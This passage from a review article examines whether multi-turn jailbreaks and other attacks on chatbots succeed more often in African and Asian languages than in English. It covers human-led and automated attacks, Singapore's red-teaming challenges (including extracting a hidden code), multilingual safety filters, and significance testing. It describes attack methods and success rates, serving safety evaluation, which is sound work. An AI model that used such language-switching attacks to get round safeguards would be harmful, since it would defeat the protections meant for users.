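The abstract and the conclusion differ on which model came top in Afrikaans and Kiswahili, perhaps because two models tied. The isiZulu minimum of 21.8% is also doubtful. A fall to that rate from an English rate of at least 52.7% would be significant with 55 conversations, but Marx and Dunaiski found no significant effect of language for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

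All four average gaps are reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a positive gap of 7.3 points in Afrikaans, but that is a difference of four conversations. The reversed gaps are unlikely to mean that the models have better safeguards in isiXhosa than in English. Marx and Dunaiski found more unrelated and garbled replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu, and attributed the lower rates to poor translation. Another possible cause is that the models write these languages badly. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found evidence of a similar problem in Punjabi, where the average attack success rate for persuasive requests about illegal activity rose from 68.9% to 82.2% when the reply had to be in English.

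The choice of scripts also favours English. Every conversation in MHJ had already worked in English against some model, and nobody had tried any of them in isiXhosa. If Marx and Dunaiski had started with 55 conversations that had worked in isiXhosa and translated them into English, the English rate might well have been the lower of the two.

### When people lead the conversation

For the second experiment, Marx and Dunaiski recruited three speakers of each language, except Kiswahili, which had one. Each person corrected a machine-translated opening message and sent it to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok in turn. They then continued in their own words for up to ten messages, using the first five messages of the English original as a guide. The same person judged whether the conversation had become harmful and stopped when it had.

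| Language | Scripted (%) | Led by people (%) | Change (points) | Range between people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 | 79.5 to 93.8 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 | 86.7 to 91.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 | one person |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 | 29.2 to 78.8 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 | 36.7 to 74.1 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether these attacks succeed. The English result does not fit well with this conclusion, because the rate rose by 15.3 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu, even though nothing needed translating. People can adapt to the model's replies, and these people also had more messages in some conversations and judged their own success. The models differed too, as the scripted averages cover all seven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the human-led sessions left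 out. Dropping that model alone would raise the scripted English average from 72.7% to 76.1%.

With native speakers, the gaps from the English rate widened slightly, from −27.0 to −30.0 points in isiXhosa and from −23.6 to −26.3 in isiZulu. They should have narrowed if bad translation had been holding down the rates in these two languages. Only the Afrikaans rate rose more than the English rate, and Afrikaans had the best machine translations to begin with.

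Results varied so much between people that the translation explanation remains possible. One isiZulu speaker succeeded in 29.2% of conversations, well below the rate for the machine-translated script, while the other two succeeded in about 77% and 79%. All three presumably wrote good isiZulu, so the spread probably reflects persistence, skill or different ideas of what counts as harmful. Excluding the least successful speaker in each language would make the gain 29 points in isiZulu and about 20 in English. With only three people per language, one person can change which explanation looks right, and the Kiswahili result depends entirely on one speaker.

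The breakdown by model is even more fragile, because it seems to cover only one person per language and to compare the most successful isiZulu attacker with the least successful English one. The isiZulu results for the three models add up to 26 harmful conversations out of 33, exactly the rate of the most successful isiZulu speaker. The English results add up to 31 out of 39, exactly the rate of the least successful English speaker. GPT-4o's higher harmful rate in isiZulu (90.9%, against 84.6% in English) may therefore reflect a difference between two people rather than between languages.

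Marx and Dunaiski's other evidence is a correlation of 0.92 between success rates and BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. They do not say how many data points it is based on, but there were probably four, one for each translated language. The average BLEU scores and scripted success rates in the paper give a similar correlation, 0.87. The points are very unlikely to be individual conversations, because each conversation either succeeded or failed, and a yes-or-no outcome almost never follows a continuous score so closely. With only four points, a correlation of 0.92 has a p-value of about 0.08. Anything else that puts Afrikaans first and isiXhosa last would also correlate strongly with success, including how well the models know each language.

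Singhania and colleagues tested the effect of translation more directly by comparing human and machine translations of the same MultiJail requests. In Italian, Arabic and Thai, the attack success rate was similar for both. In Bengali, machine translation lowered it by less than five percentage points. This fits the idea that bad translation makes attacks fail, though the effect is much smaller than the reversed gaps in isiXhosa and isiZulu. The comparison covers only the first turn, so it doesn't measure how much errors build up in later turns, and machine translation is far better for Bengali than for isiXhosa.

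### Automated attackers that read the replies

In the main experiment by Singhania and colleagues at Amazon, an attacker model wrote each new message in English after reading a translation of the last reply. Amazon's translation service translated in both directions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the English versions. Attacks succeeded more often in the other languages than in English, the opposite of the result with the African scripts. Averaged over six models, the attack success rate after five turns was 40.9% in English, 44.7% in Spanish, 48.5% in French, 53.0% in German, 59.0% in Arabic, 65.8% in Hindi and 71.1% in Japanese.

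The models differed widely. Llama 3.1-8B was the safest in English, at 27.0%, but reached 65.4% in Japanese. Mistral Large 2 went from 40.2% to 58.2%, and was slightly safer in Spanish than in English. Singhania and colleagues note that Meta does not officially support Japanese in its Llama models, which may explain part of the Llama models' gap. They also note that these models did better in Arabic, which is also unsupported, than in Hindi, which Meta does support.

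Excluding the two smallest models, the gap between English and Japanese doubled from 13 percentage points in the first turn to 26 in the fifth. The rate for the remaining models rose from 21% to 36% in English and from 34% to 62% in Japanese. Singhania and colleagues suggest that safety tuning consists mostly of short English conversations, which would leave models weakest in long conversations in other languages.

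The scoring could produce the same pattern without any such weakness. A conversation counts as unsafe once any reply in it is unsafe, so a constant difference per reply adds up over the turns. If every reply has a 2% chance of being unsafe in English and a 5% chance in Japanese, whatever the turn, the gap is 3 points after one turn and 13 points after five (9.6% against 22.6%). False alarms add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flags safe replies slightly more often in translated Japanese than in English would also produce a widening gap.

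Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, used newer models and did not find the same pattern. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. One model planned each attack in English, and a second carried out the plan in the language under test, adapting to the replies. Each attack could use up to ten plans of up to ten turns each. In English, these attacks raised Qwen3-Next's score for completing harmful tasks from 35.1 out of 100 with a single request to 72.7. Neither that score nor the attack success rate was consistently higher in languages with less training text.

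This design avoids some of the problems in the other tests. The plans were the same in every language, and the completion score depends on which tools the agent used and how, so the grader does not need to understand Telugu prose. But a harmful task with several steps takes more skill than a harmful answer. An agent that is worse at using tools in Telugu will look safer, and so will an agent whose attacker writes poor Telugu. The result is evidence against a general rule that attacks succeed more often in languages with less text. It is weaker evidence that the models' safeguards are equally good in all seven languages.

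### Fixed histories in Chinese and English

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) has 4,053 Chinese and English dialogues of three to ten turns. Human annotators wrote the user's side, and GPT-4 or one of two Chinese models, Doubao and ChatGLM, supplied the replies. A model under test continues from this stored history rather than from its own earlier replies. Every model therefore faces the same conversation, and errors cannot build up. But the history contains replies that the tested model might never have given, so a model that would have refused at the first turn gets no credit for it.

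A judge model scores each new reply from 1 to 10, and an attack succeeds if the lowest score in the dialogue is below 7. Of the 19 models tested, Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.6%. Cao and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini had marked weaknesses in Chinese, that Yi-34B-Chat did well in both Chinese and English, and that Llama 3.1-8B, which they tested only in English, had the lowest English scores.

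The models are ranked within each language, so a model can come last in Chinese while scoring as well there as in English. The two halves of the benchmark also differ in size (2,037 dialogues are in English), so some dialogues have no counterpart in the other language. Most models' average scores lie between 6.6 and 8.3, close to the cut-off. If the judge marked Chinese replies half a point more harshly, the attack success rate could change substantially even if the models behaved the same.

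### Two challenges in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has twice invited experts from across Asia to look for failures in AI models, in English and in their own languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers the first challenge, in November 2024, in which 54 people from nine countries tried to elicit cultural stereotypes from four models. Annotators judged 408 of the 829 flagged English responses to be biased (49.2%), and 927 of the 1,380 flagged responses in regional languages (67.2%).

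Participants flagged only the responses they thought were biased, so the percentages show how often annotators agreed with them, and the 18-point difference is not a language gap in the usual sense. IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English responses, while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones. Participants also chose their own prompts, and probably wrote better ones in their own languages. IMDA mentions language competence and other confounding factors, and describes the results as indicative.

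The challenge provides even less evidence about long conversations, because participants could send at most three prompts and earned more points for using fewer. Of the successes, 86.1% took only one prompt. IMDA also told participants to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers, so the results concern bias in everyday use more than unsafe compliance.

The second challenge, in January 2026, was more adversarial. More than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract a hidden code from seven simulated chatbot applications, which ran on Google's Gemma 3 or on SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model based on Gemma 3. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the success rate for four broad types of attack.

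| Type of attack | English | Regional languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hidden by wording | 48.2 | 58.9 | +10.8 |
| Unusual text or formats | 21.6 | 52.5 | +31.0 |
| Social and cultural cues | 37.6 | 26.3 | −11.3 |
| Request framed as another task | 46.3 | 47.3 | +1.0 |

Only two of the four differences are clearly positive. The reversed difference is surprising, because several participants reported that local expressions and forms of politeness made their attacks easier. Their best examples may have been memorable exceptions. For example, one attempt in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, achieved what took 58 attempts in English. The success rate per attempt also depends on the attackers, since someone who keeps trying a failing approach lowers it.

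Both halves used the same seven applications, translated by machine and checked by the partner institutes, so the tasks were better matched than in 2024. But the code was secret only under the application's instructions, so protecting it depends on how well a model follows instructions in each language. That can differ from how reliably the model refuses to help with fraud or weapons.

### Benchmarks in one language

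Most collections of adversarial dialogues cannot measure a language gap because each is in only one language. Cao and colleagues' survey of earlier multi-turn benchmarks lists CoSafe, RED QUEEN and a test for prompt leakage as English-only, and SC-Safety as Chinese-only. MHJ, the source of Marx and Dunaiski's scripts, is also in English.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used English for *MultiBreak*, a much larger benchmark of 10,389 adversarial dialogues covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. When they compared it with other collections, they used only the English half of SafeDialBench. They trained models to write attacks, tried the attacks on five other models and kept those that succeeded most often. Translating MultiBreak to compare languages would therefore raise the same problem as translating MHJ, because the dialogues were selected for working in English.

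## Filters and other added defences across languages

A chatbot's refusal of a harmful request may not come from the model, because many companies add other defences. An input filter is a separate classifier, often a small language model, that checks each request before the model receives it. An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. A safety instruction is text added to every conversation, such as a reminder to check answers for harm. A company can also translate conversations into English before screening them, so that it needs only an English filter.

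Each defence can fail even in a language where the model itself refuses reliably. A filter trained mostly on English may let a harmful Zulu request or reply through, or block a harmless one that contains an alarming word. A long safety instruction can confuse a small model, especially if the instruction and the request are in different languages. A translation program may lose the harmful part of a request, or make an ordinary idiom sound like a threat.

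If the model still refuses the harmful requests that a filter misses, those misses do not change the unsafe compliance rate. The filter's false alarms still block requests that the model would have answered properly.

### A safety instruction and an output filter in ten languages

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models on 200 requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench. The languages were English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They sent each request on its own and with two types of attack, one that disguises the form of the request and one that adds text designed to prevent a refusal. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and native speakers checked samples in every language except Swahili.

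The safety instruction is adapted from an earlier method in which a model labels its own output as harmful or harmless. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to plain HarmBench requests, without and then with the instruction. The second figure in each pair is calculated from the starting rates and percentage changes in the paper.

| Model | English | Bengali | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
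| GPT-4o | 4.0 → 0.0 | 8.0 → 0.0 | +4.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.0 | −4.5 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 → 27.5 | 44.5 → 36.0 | +33.0 → +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 → 8.0 | 15.5 → 4.0 | +13.5 → −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.0 → 11.5 | 54.0 → 59.5 | +48.0 → +48.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 13.5 → 6.5 | 38.0 → 29.5 | +24.5 → +23.0 |

The instruction worked well for the two closed models, although they gave few unsafe answers to begin with. For Llama 3.1-70B, it halved the rate of unsafe answers in English but cut the Bengali rate by less than a quarter. The gap between languages shrank by 24.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but 16 of those points came from a rise in the English rate.

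Atil and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-7B is poor at following instructions. That does not explain why its unsafe rate fell in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, where it presumably follows instructions even less well. The extra text may have led to more garbled replies in those languages, and the unsafe rate leaves out garbled replies.

The percentage changes can also mislead when the starting rate is tiny. On AdvBench, the instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate in English by 1,500%, from 3 to 48 of the 520 requests. The AdvBench results include percentage changes from a starting rate of zero, which cannot be calculated, so the HarmBench figures are more reliable.

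Attacks changed which languages were safest. English was the safest language overall for plain requests and the least safe when the attack disguised the request's form. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual requests in languages they know well. If so, Telugu was safest under attack because the models knew it too poorly to follow the attacks.

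The instruction was much less reliable against the attack that adds text to prevent a refusal. It cut GPT-4o's unsafe rate from 15.0% to 0.5% in English and from 82.0% to 25.0% in Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B's English rate fell only from 99.0% to 97.5%. Llama 3.1-70B's English rate rose from 47.5% to 84.5%. This removed a 40-point gap between English and Bengali, but only because the model became about as unsafe in English as in Bengali.

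Atil and colleagues also trained a small output filter on Qwen2.5-7B's replies to plain HarmBench requests. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of unsafe replies that the filter catches) and precision (the share of flagged replies that are unsafe) and is 1 for a perfect filter. The best versions scored 0.89 on other replies from Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.87 and 0.89 on all six models' replies to the two attacks. On the other five models' replies to plain requests, the best score was only 0.68. That version caught 89% of the unsafe replies, but 45% of the replies it flagged were safe.

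According to Atil and colleagues, unsafe replies are easier to detect when the request contains an attack. Part of the difference may come from how common unsafe replies were. About 15% of the five models' replies to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 47% of all six models' replies to the attack that disguises the request. When fewer replies are unsafe, false alarms make up a larger share of what a filter flags, even if the filter is just as good at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. The filter's best and worst languages changed from version to version.

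### Filters trained for many languages

Two widely used open-weight filters cover far more languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained the *PolyGuard* filters for 17 languages, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's filters for 119. Both depend heavily on machine translation. Of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million come from machine translations of an English dataset and keep the English labels. The rest are real conversations with chatbots. Human reviewers checked 50 items per language and rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdicts on whether a text was harmful nearly always matched between the English and the translation, but individual reviewers agreed only moderately, even about the English.

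PolyGuard covers no low-resource languages, because Kumar and colleagues found no models good enough to produce the training data. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, many of them low-resource, but Chinese and English make up 48.5% of its training data, another 11 languages make up most of the rest, and the remaining languages share 5.6%. Alibaba translated its safety data into only 15 additional languages, so in most of the 119 the filter relies on what the underlying Qwen 3 model learned in pretraining.

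The table shows how well filters detect harmful prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic text. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100, taken from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. WildGuard is a filter trained on English data, and Llama Guard is Meta's filter. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in its strict setting and as safe in its loose one.

| Filter | English | Chinese | Arabic | 30 other languages |
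|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

Multilingual training helps filters work across languages. WildGuard is the best of these filters in English but nearly useless in Arabic, while the multilingually trained PolyGuard scores only six points lower in Arabic than in English. Llama Guard 3 scores about the same in every language because it does poorly in all of them. Its scores in Chinese and Arabic are close to its English score even though, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), neither is among the eight languages that Llama Guard supports.

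The choice of setting matters as much as the choice of filter. With the strict setting, Qwen3Guard scores 8 points lower in the 30 other languages than in English, and with the loose setting it scores 31 points lower. A company that relaxes the filter to reduce false alarms could widen the difference between languages without changing the model or the filter's training. Scores are more even across languages when the filter checks replies. On a translated set of replies, Qwen3Guard-8B scores between 76 and 79 with both settings in every language listed, but none of those languages is low-resource.

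F1 does not show whether a filter's errors are misses or false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues measured the two separately in 11 languages. They used hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults, and harmless statements that resemble hateful ones, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. The table gives percentages for four of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B false alarms | Qwen3Guard-8B misses | PolyGuard false alarms | PolyGuard misses |
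|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 5.5 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi (Latin script) | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

PolyGuard flags more Arabic statements of both kinds, hateful and harmless, which makes it appear to protect Arabic speakers much better. Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how often each filter gives a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. Both filters do so 59% of the time in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, compared with 84% for Qwen3Guard and 87% for PolyGuard in English. A larger filter helped little in Arabic or Hindi, whereas the average across the other nine languages rose from 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% for the 8B version.

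PolyGuard's training covers both Arabic and Hindi, though the Hindi translations were presumably in the usual Devanagari script. The filters' main task is to screen requests to chatbots, and hate speech falls outside it. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds competing systems. The differences between languages are still hard to dismiss, because the same filters do far better on the same kind of statement in German.

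### African languages and translating first

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight filters and seven general-purpose models in ten African languages. They started from questions written by African professionals such as doctors, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote a policy for each question, and two other models wrote one dialogue that follows the policy and one that breaks it. The filter has to tell which dialogue breaks the policy. In one example, a chatbot breaks the policy by telling a Nigerian woman that starting a ministry can be lucrative.

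The table gives F1 scores for six of the 15 systems. In the middle column, the dialogue is in an African language and the policy is in English.

| System | All in English | Dialogue translated | Dialogue and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
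| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

PolyGuard's steady score is weak evidence of quality, because a filter that flagged every dialogue would score about 67 if half the dialogues break the policy, as the design implies. The top three rows are filters with fixed categories of harm, and advice about a lucrative ministry fits none of them. Their low English scores therefore reflect the task as much as the quality of the filters, but Qwen3Guard's 33-point fall when only the dialogue changes language suggests a problem with African languages.

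The bottom three systems can apply a policy supplied with the dialogue, and all three did better when the policy stayed in English. Translating the policy lowered the score of the largest gpt-oss-safeguard model by another 29.5 points. A company using such a filter can avoid this loss by keeping its policies in English.

Some general-purpose models also beat filters of the same size. With English policies and dialogues in African languages, Llama 3.1-8B scored 77.3 and the filter Llama Guard 3-8B scored 44.5. An operator could therefore add a filter that handles the user's language less well than the model does.

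When Abdullahi and colleagues compared systems with everything translated, the error rate across those systems was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Luganda rate is based on only 74 test items and the Nyanja rate on only 39. Google Translate produced all the African-language versions, and native speakers checked just 20 items in each of four languages, so some of these errors may be due to the translations.

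Translating conversations into English before screening would let a company use filters in the language where they work best. *AfriGuard* tested this indirectly by giving filters the same prompts in ten African languages and in English. Nearly all the filters did better in English. In the African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other filters mostly flagged harmless ones.

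The English results probably exaggerate the benefit of translating prompts into English before filtering them. *AfriGuard*'s prompts were originally in English, and people and software translated them into African languages. A company would have to translate users' prompts into English, and any translation errors would reach the filter. An alternative is to train a filter on the African languages themselves. *AfriGuard* did this with a model of 270 million parameters, which performed about as well as some models up to 30 times larger, although the training and test prompts came from the same process.

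### Telling the model from the filter

The Anti-Defamation League's results in Persian could have come from filters as well as from the models, as could those of any test of a finished product. Suppose two companies use the same model, which gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in each language, English and Swahili. The first company adds no filter, so its product has no language gap. The second adds an output filter that stops 18 of the 20 unsafe answers in English but only 10 of the 20 in Swahili, which leaves 2 in English and 10 in Swahili, a gap of 8 percentage points. The second product is safer in both languages, yet a tester might conclude that its model had worse safety training in Swahili.

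Products can also block more requests in African languages than in English. To choose a judge model, *AfriGuard* asked three commercial models to assess replies to its prompts. Some of these requests failed or were blocked even after three retries. The table gives the percentage that failed.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Harmless, English | Harmless, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
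| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9 | 70.8 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2 | 36.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*AfriGuard* does not distinguish blocks by a filter from refusals by the model. Counting every failure as a refusal would make Gemini's safety training seem much stronger in African languages than in English. Its filter may instead be more cautious about text in those languages, though it blocked none of the harmless prompts. The large differences between the three developers could also come from their filters, their models or both.

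The same uncertainty affects the comparison by Atil and colleagues, who used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 through their developers' services but tested the Qwen and Llama models as open-weight models. Sonnet's reversed gap in Bengali could come from its training or from a filter. Sonnet's replies to attacks often included an explanation of why the requested action was dangerous, which a classifier that only blocks text cannot produce, so at least some of its resistance probably comes from the model itself.

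Researchers can measure a filter's effect by running an open-weight model with and without it, but usually only the developer can do this for a closed product. The small gaps that *ROK-FORTRESS* found for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on MultiJail may therefore be partly due to filters. But Llama 4 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public, had no positive gap. Unless the study ran those two models through a service with its own filter, their results show that a model without a filter can be about as safe in Bengali, Javanese and Swahili as in high-resource languages.

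## How to test whether a difference is real

A measured gap between languages can be due to chance alone, because a test covers only some of the harmful requests people might make, and a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if no true difference existed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value can be misleading if the test's assumptions are wrong, especially those about which results count as separate observations.

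### Rebuilding a chi-square test

Marx and Dunaiski report a chi-square statistic of 92.58 for the effect of language on harmful replies in their scripted conversations in English and four African languages. Their percentages are enough to recalculate it. Each language has 385 results, and the average rates imply the counts in the table. Of the 1,925 conversations, 1,152 turned harmful. If language made no difference, the expected counts for each language would be about 230.4 harmful results and 154.6 others. The last two columns give the squared difference from the expected count, divided by the expected count.

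| Language | Harmful results | Difference from 230.4 | Contribution, harmful | Contribution, not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 280 | +49.6 | 10.68 | 15.91 |
| Afrikaans | 267 | +36.6 | 5.81 | 8.66 |
| Kiswahili | 240 | +9.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| isiZulu | 189 | −41.4 | 7.44 | 11.09 |
| isiXhosa | 176 | −54.4 | 12.84 | 19.14 |

The contributions add up to 92.58. The test has four degrees of freedom, because the total and any four of the five counts determine the fifth. With four degrees of freedom, chance produces a value above 9.49 only 5% of the time, so 92.58 looks far too large to be due to chance.

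Cramér's V measures the strength of an association more directly than the chi-squared statistic, which also grows with the number of observations. For a table with two outcomes, V is the square root of the ratio of chi-squared to the number of observations. It ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (language fully determines the outcome). Here it is about 0.22, a modest association.

The calculation treats the 385 results in each language as independent, but they come from only 55 conversations, each tried on seven models. A conversation that fails against one model may well fail against the others too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the statistic by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. If all seven models always gave the same result, the most extreme case, ρ would be 1 and the design effect would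 be 7. The 385 results would then contain no more information than 55, and the statistic would fall to 92.58 / 7, or about 13.2. That is still above 9.49, with a p-value of about 0.01.

The models' success rates differed widely even in English, so the models cannot all have given the same results, and the true design effect must be smaller than 7. The difference between languages is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in which scripts were used. This does not show what caused the difference, since garbled translations could produce it as easily as better safeguards. The result also applies only to these seven models. Generalising to chatbots as a whole would require treating the models as the sample, and seven is a small sample.

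Unadjusted calculations like the original one are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations understate the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, by 40% to 60%.

### Pairing the same requests

Models refuse some requests more readily than others in any language, and comparing outcomes request by request removes this source of noise. For two conditions and a yes-or-no outcome, the usual method is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, the requests whose outcome differs between the conditions.

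Zhou and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash two versions of 188 harmful requests, one with the instruction in Spanish and one with the harmful content in Spanish. The model refused only the first version of 12 requests and only the second version of 2. The refusal rates therefore differ by (12 − 2) / 188, or 5.3 percentage points. If the version made no difference, each of these 14 refusals would be equally likely to occur in either version. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 occurs in 212 of the 16,384 possible sequences, so the exact p-value is 0.013. The 174 requests with the same outcome in both versions affect the size of the difference but not the p-value.

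Dahir used the same test on refusals in English and Somali, where the gaps are so large that the test is hardly needed. Llama-3.1-8B refused 93 requests only in English and none only in Somali. Dahir's totals also allow a test of compliance for two of the four models. These two complied with no English requests, so every Somali compliance is a discordant pair. Llama complied with 12 requests in Somali (p = 0.0005) and Google's Gemma-2-9B with 10 (p = 0.002). Gemma's result is better evidence of harmful help, because nine of its ten replies were coherent Somali.

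Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions, and it can find differences that an ordinary chi-square test misses. Zhou and colleagues used it to check their quality control, in which a language model judged whether 245 requests had kept their meaning in each of nine language combinations. The model returned no verdict on 11 to 16 requests per combination. A chi-square test on these nine counts shows no sign of a difference (2.3 with eight degrees of freedom, p = 0.97), whereas Cochran's Q gives 21.4 (p = 0.006).

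The results differ because the chi-square test treats 239 of the requests as noise, while Cochran's Q leaves them out. Of these, 229 had a verdict in every combination and 10 had none in any, so they contain no information about differences between the combinations. Cochran's Q therefore uses only six requests, which is very few for a p-value based on a large-sample approximation, and Zhou and colleagues call the test exploratory.

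The bootstrap is more flexible than McNemar's test because it also works for quantities that test cannot handle, such as the difference between two gaps. A computer draws 188 requests at random from the original 188, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both outcomes of each request together, calculates the difference and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, which runs from 1.6 to 9.1 points for Gemini's 5.3-point difference.

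The computer must draw whole requests, with all their translations and paraphrases, because versions of one request are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) illustrates this with MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages. The standard error of a model's overall score was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent, but 1.62 points when they were grouped by problem, a design effect of about 3.5. The same overlap helps when comparing languages, because a request that is hard to refuse in both languages raises both rates and drops out of the difference.

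### Testing many differences at once

A study with many languages and models makes many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair at the 0.05 level produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of runs, while a single overall test of whether any of the models differed produced one in 5.2%. Mandujano Reyes recommends running the overall test first, then comparing pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons.

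Holm's method, a common correction, sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. The procedure keeps the chance of even one false positive across all the tests below 5%. Zhou and colleagues planned six tests. Gemini's p-value of 0.013 tied for second smallest, so Holm's method multiplies the unrounded value by five, which gives 0.065.

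The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false positives but aims to keep their expected share of the significant results below 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. If a test with a larger p-value ends up with a smaller adjusted value, the method lowers the earlier adjusted value to match. The next table shows both methods applied to Gemini's result, first with the six planned tests and then with all 46 tests in the run.

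| Correction | Number of tests | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.013 |
| Holm | 6 | 0.065 |
| Holm | 46 | 0.414 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 6 | 0.026 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 46 | 0.037 |

The 5.3-point estimate is the same in every row. Holm's method suits a study that will publicly name a model as unsafe in some language, because one false accusation would do damage. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first pass over 78 languages to decide which to test more closely. Researchers should choose the method and the set of tests before they see the results, as Zhou and colleagues did for their six tests. With labels from a second judge model, the same comparison had an adjusted p-value of 0.017 under Holm's method, so the evidence for this effect is suggestive but far from settled.

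The bootstrap interval of 1.6 to 9.1 points excludes zero, but this is consistent with the 0.065 because the interval is for a single comparison and makes no allowance for the other five.

### Does the gap differ between models?

Training can explain why one model has a language gap and another doesn't only if the gaps really differ. Testing this requires comparing the gaps directly, because a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in another do not show that the models differ. In DeepSeek's model, Zhou and colleagues found a 5.8-point difference between the Spanish and Chinese versions of their effect, which remained significant after correction. In Gemini, the difference was 0.0. But the direct comparison of the two models gave a difference of 5.9 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 12.4 (p = 0.07), so the study does not establish that they differ. Similarly, Marx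 and Dunaiski found a significant effect of language in every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but this does not show that Flash-Lite behaves differently from the others.

The direct test is for an interaction between language and model, usually in a mixed-effects logistic model. This predicts the odds of an unsafe answer, the probability of one divided by the probability of any other answer. For request *i* in language *l* to model *m*, it can take this form:

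log odds of an unsafe answer = μ + βₗ + αₘ + γₗₘ + uᵢ + vᵢₗ

If English and one model serve as the baseline, each term has a simple meaning:

- μ is the log odds for a typical request to the baseline model in English.
- βₗ is the baseline model's language gap on the log-odds scale.
- αₘ is how much less safe model *m* is than the baseline model in English.
- γₗₘ is the interaction, the amount by which model *m*'s gap in language *l* differs from the baseline model's.
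- uᵢ is a random effect for the request, which is high for requests that tend to get unsafe answers from every model.
- vᵢₗ is a random effect for one translation of one request, such as a botched Yoruba version that all the models received.

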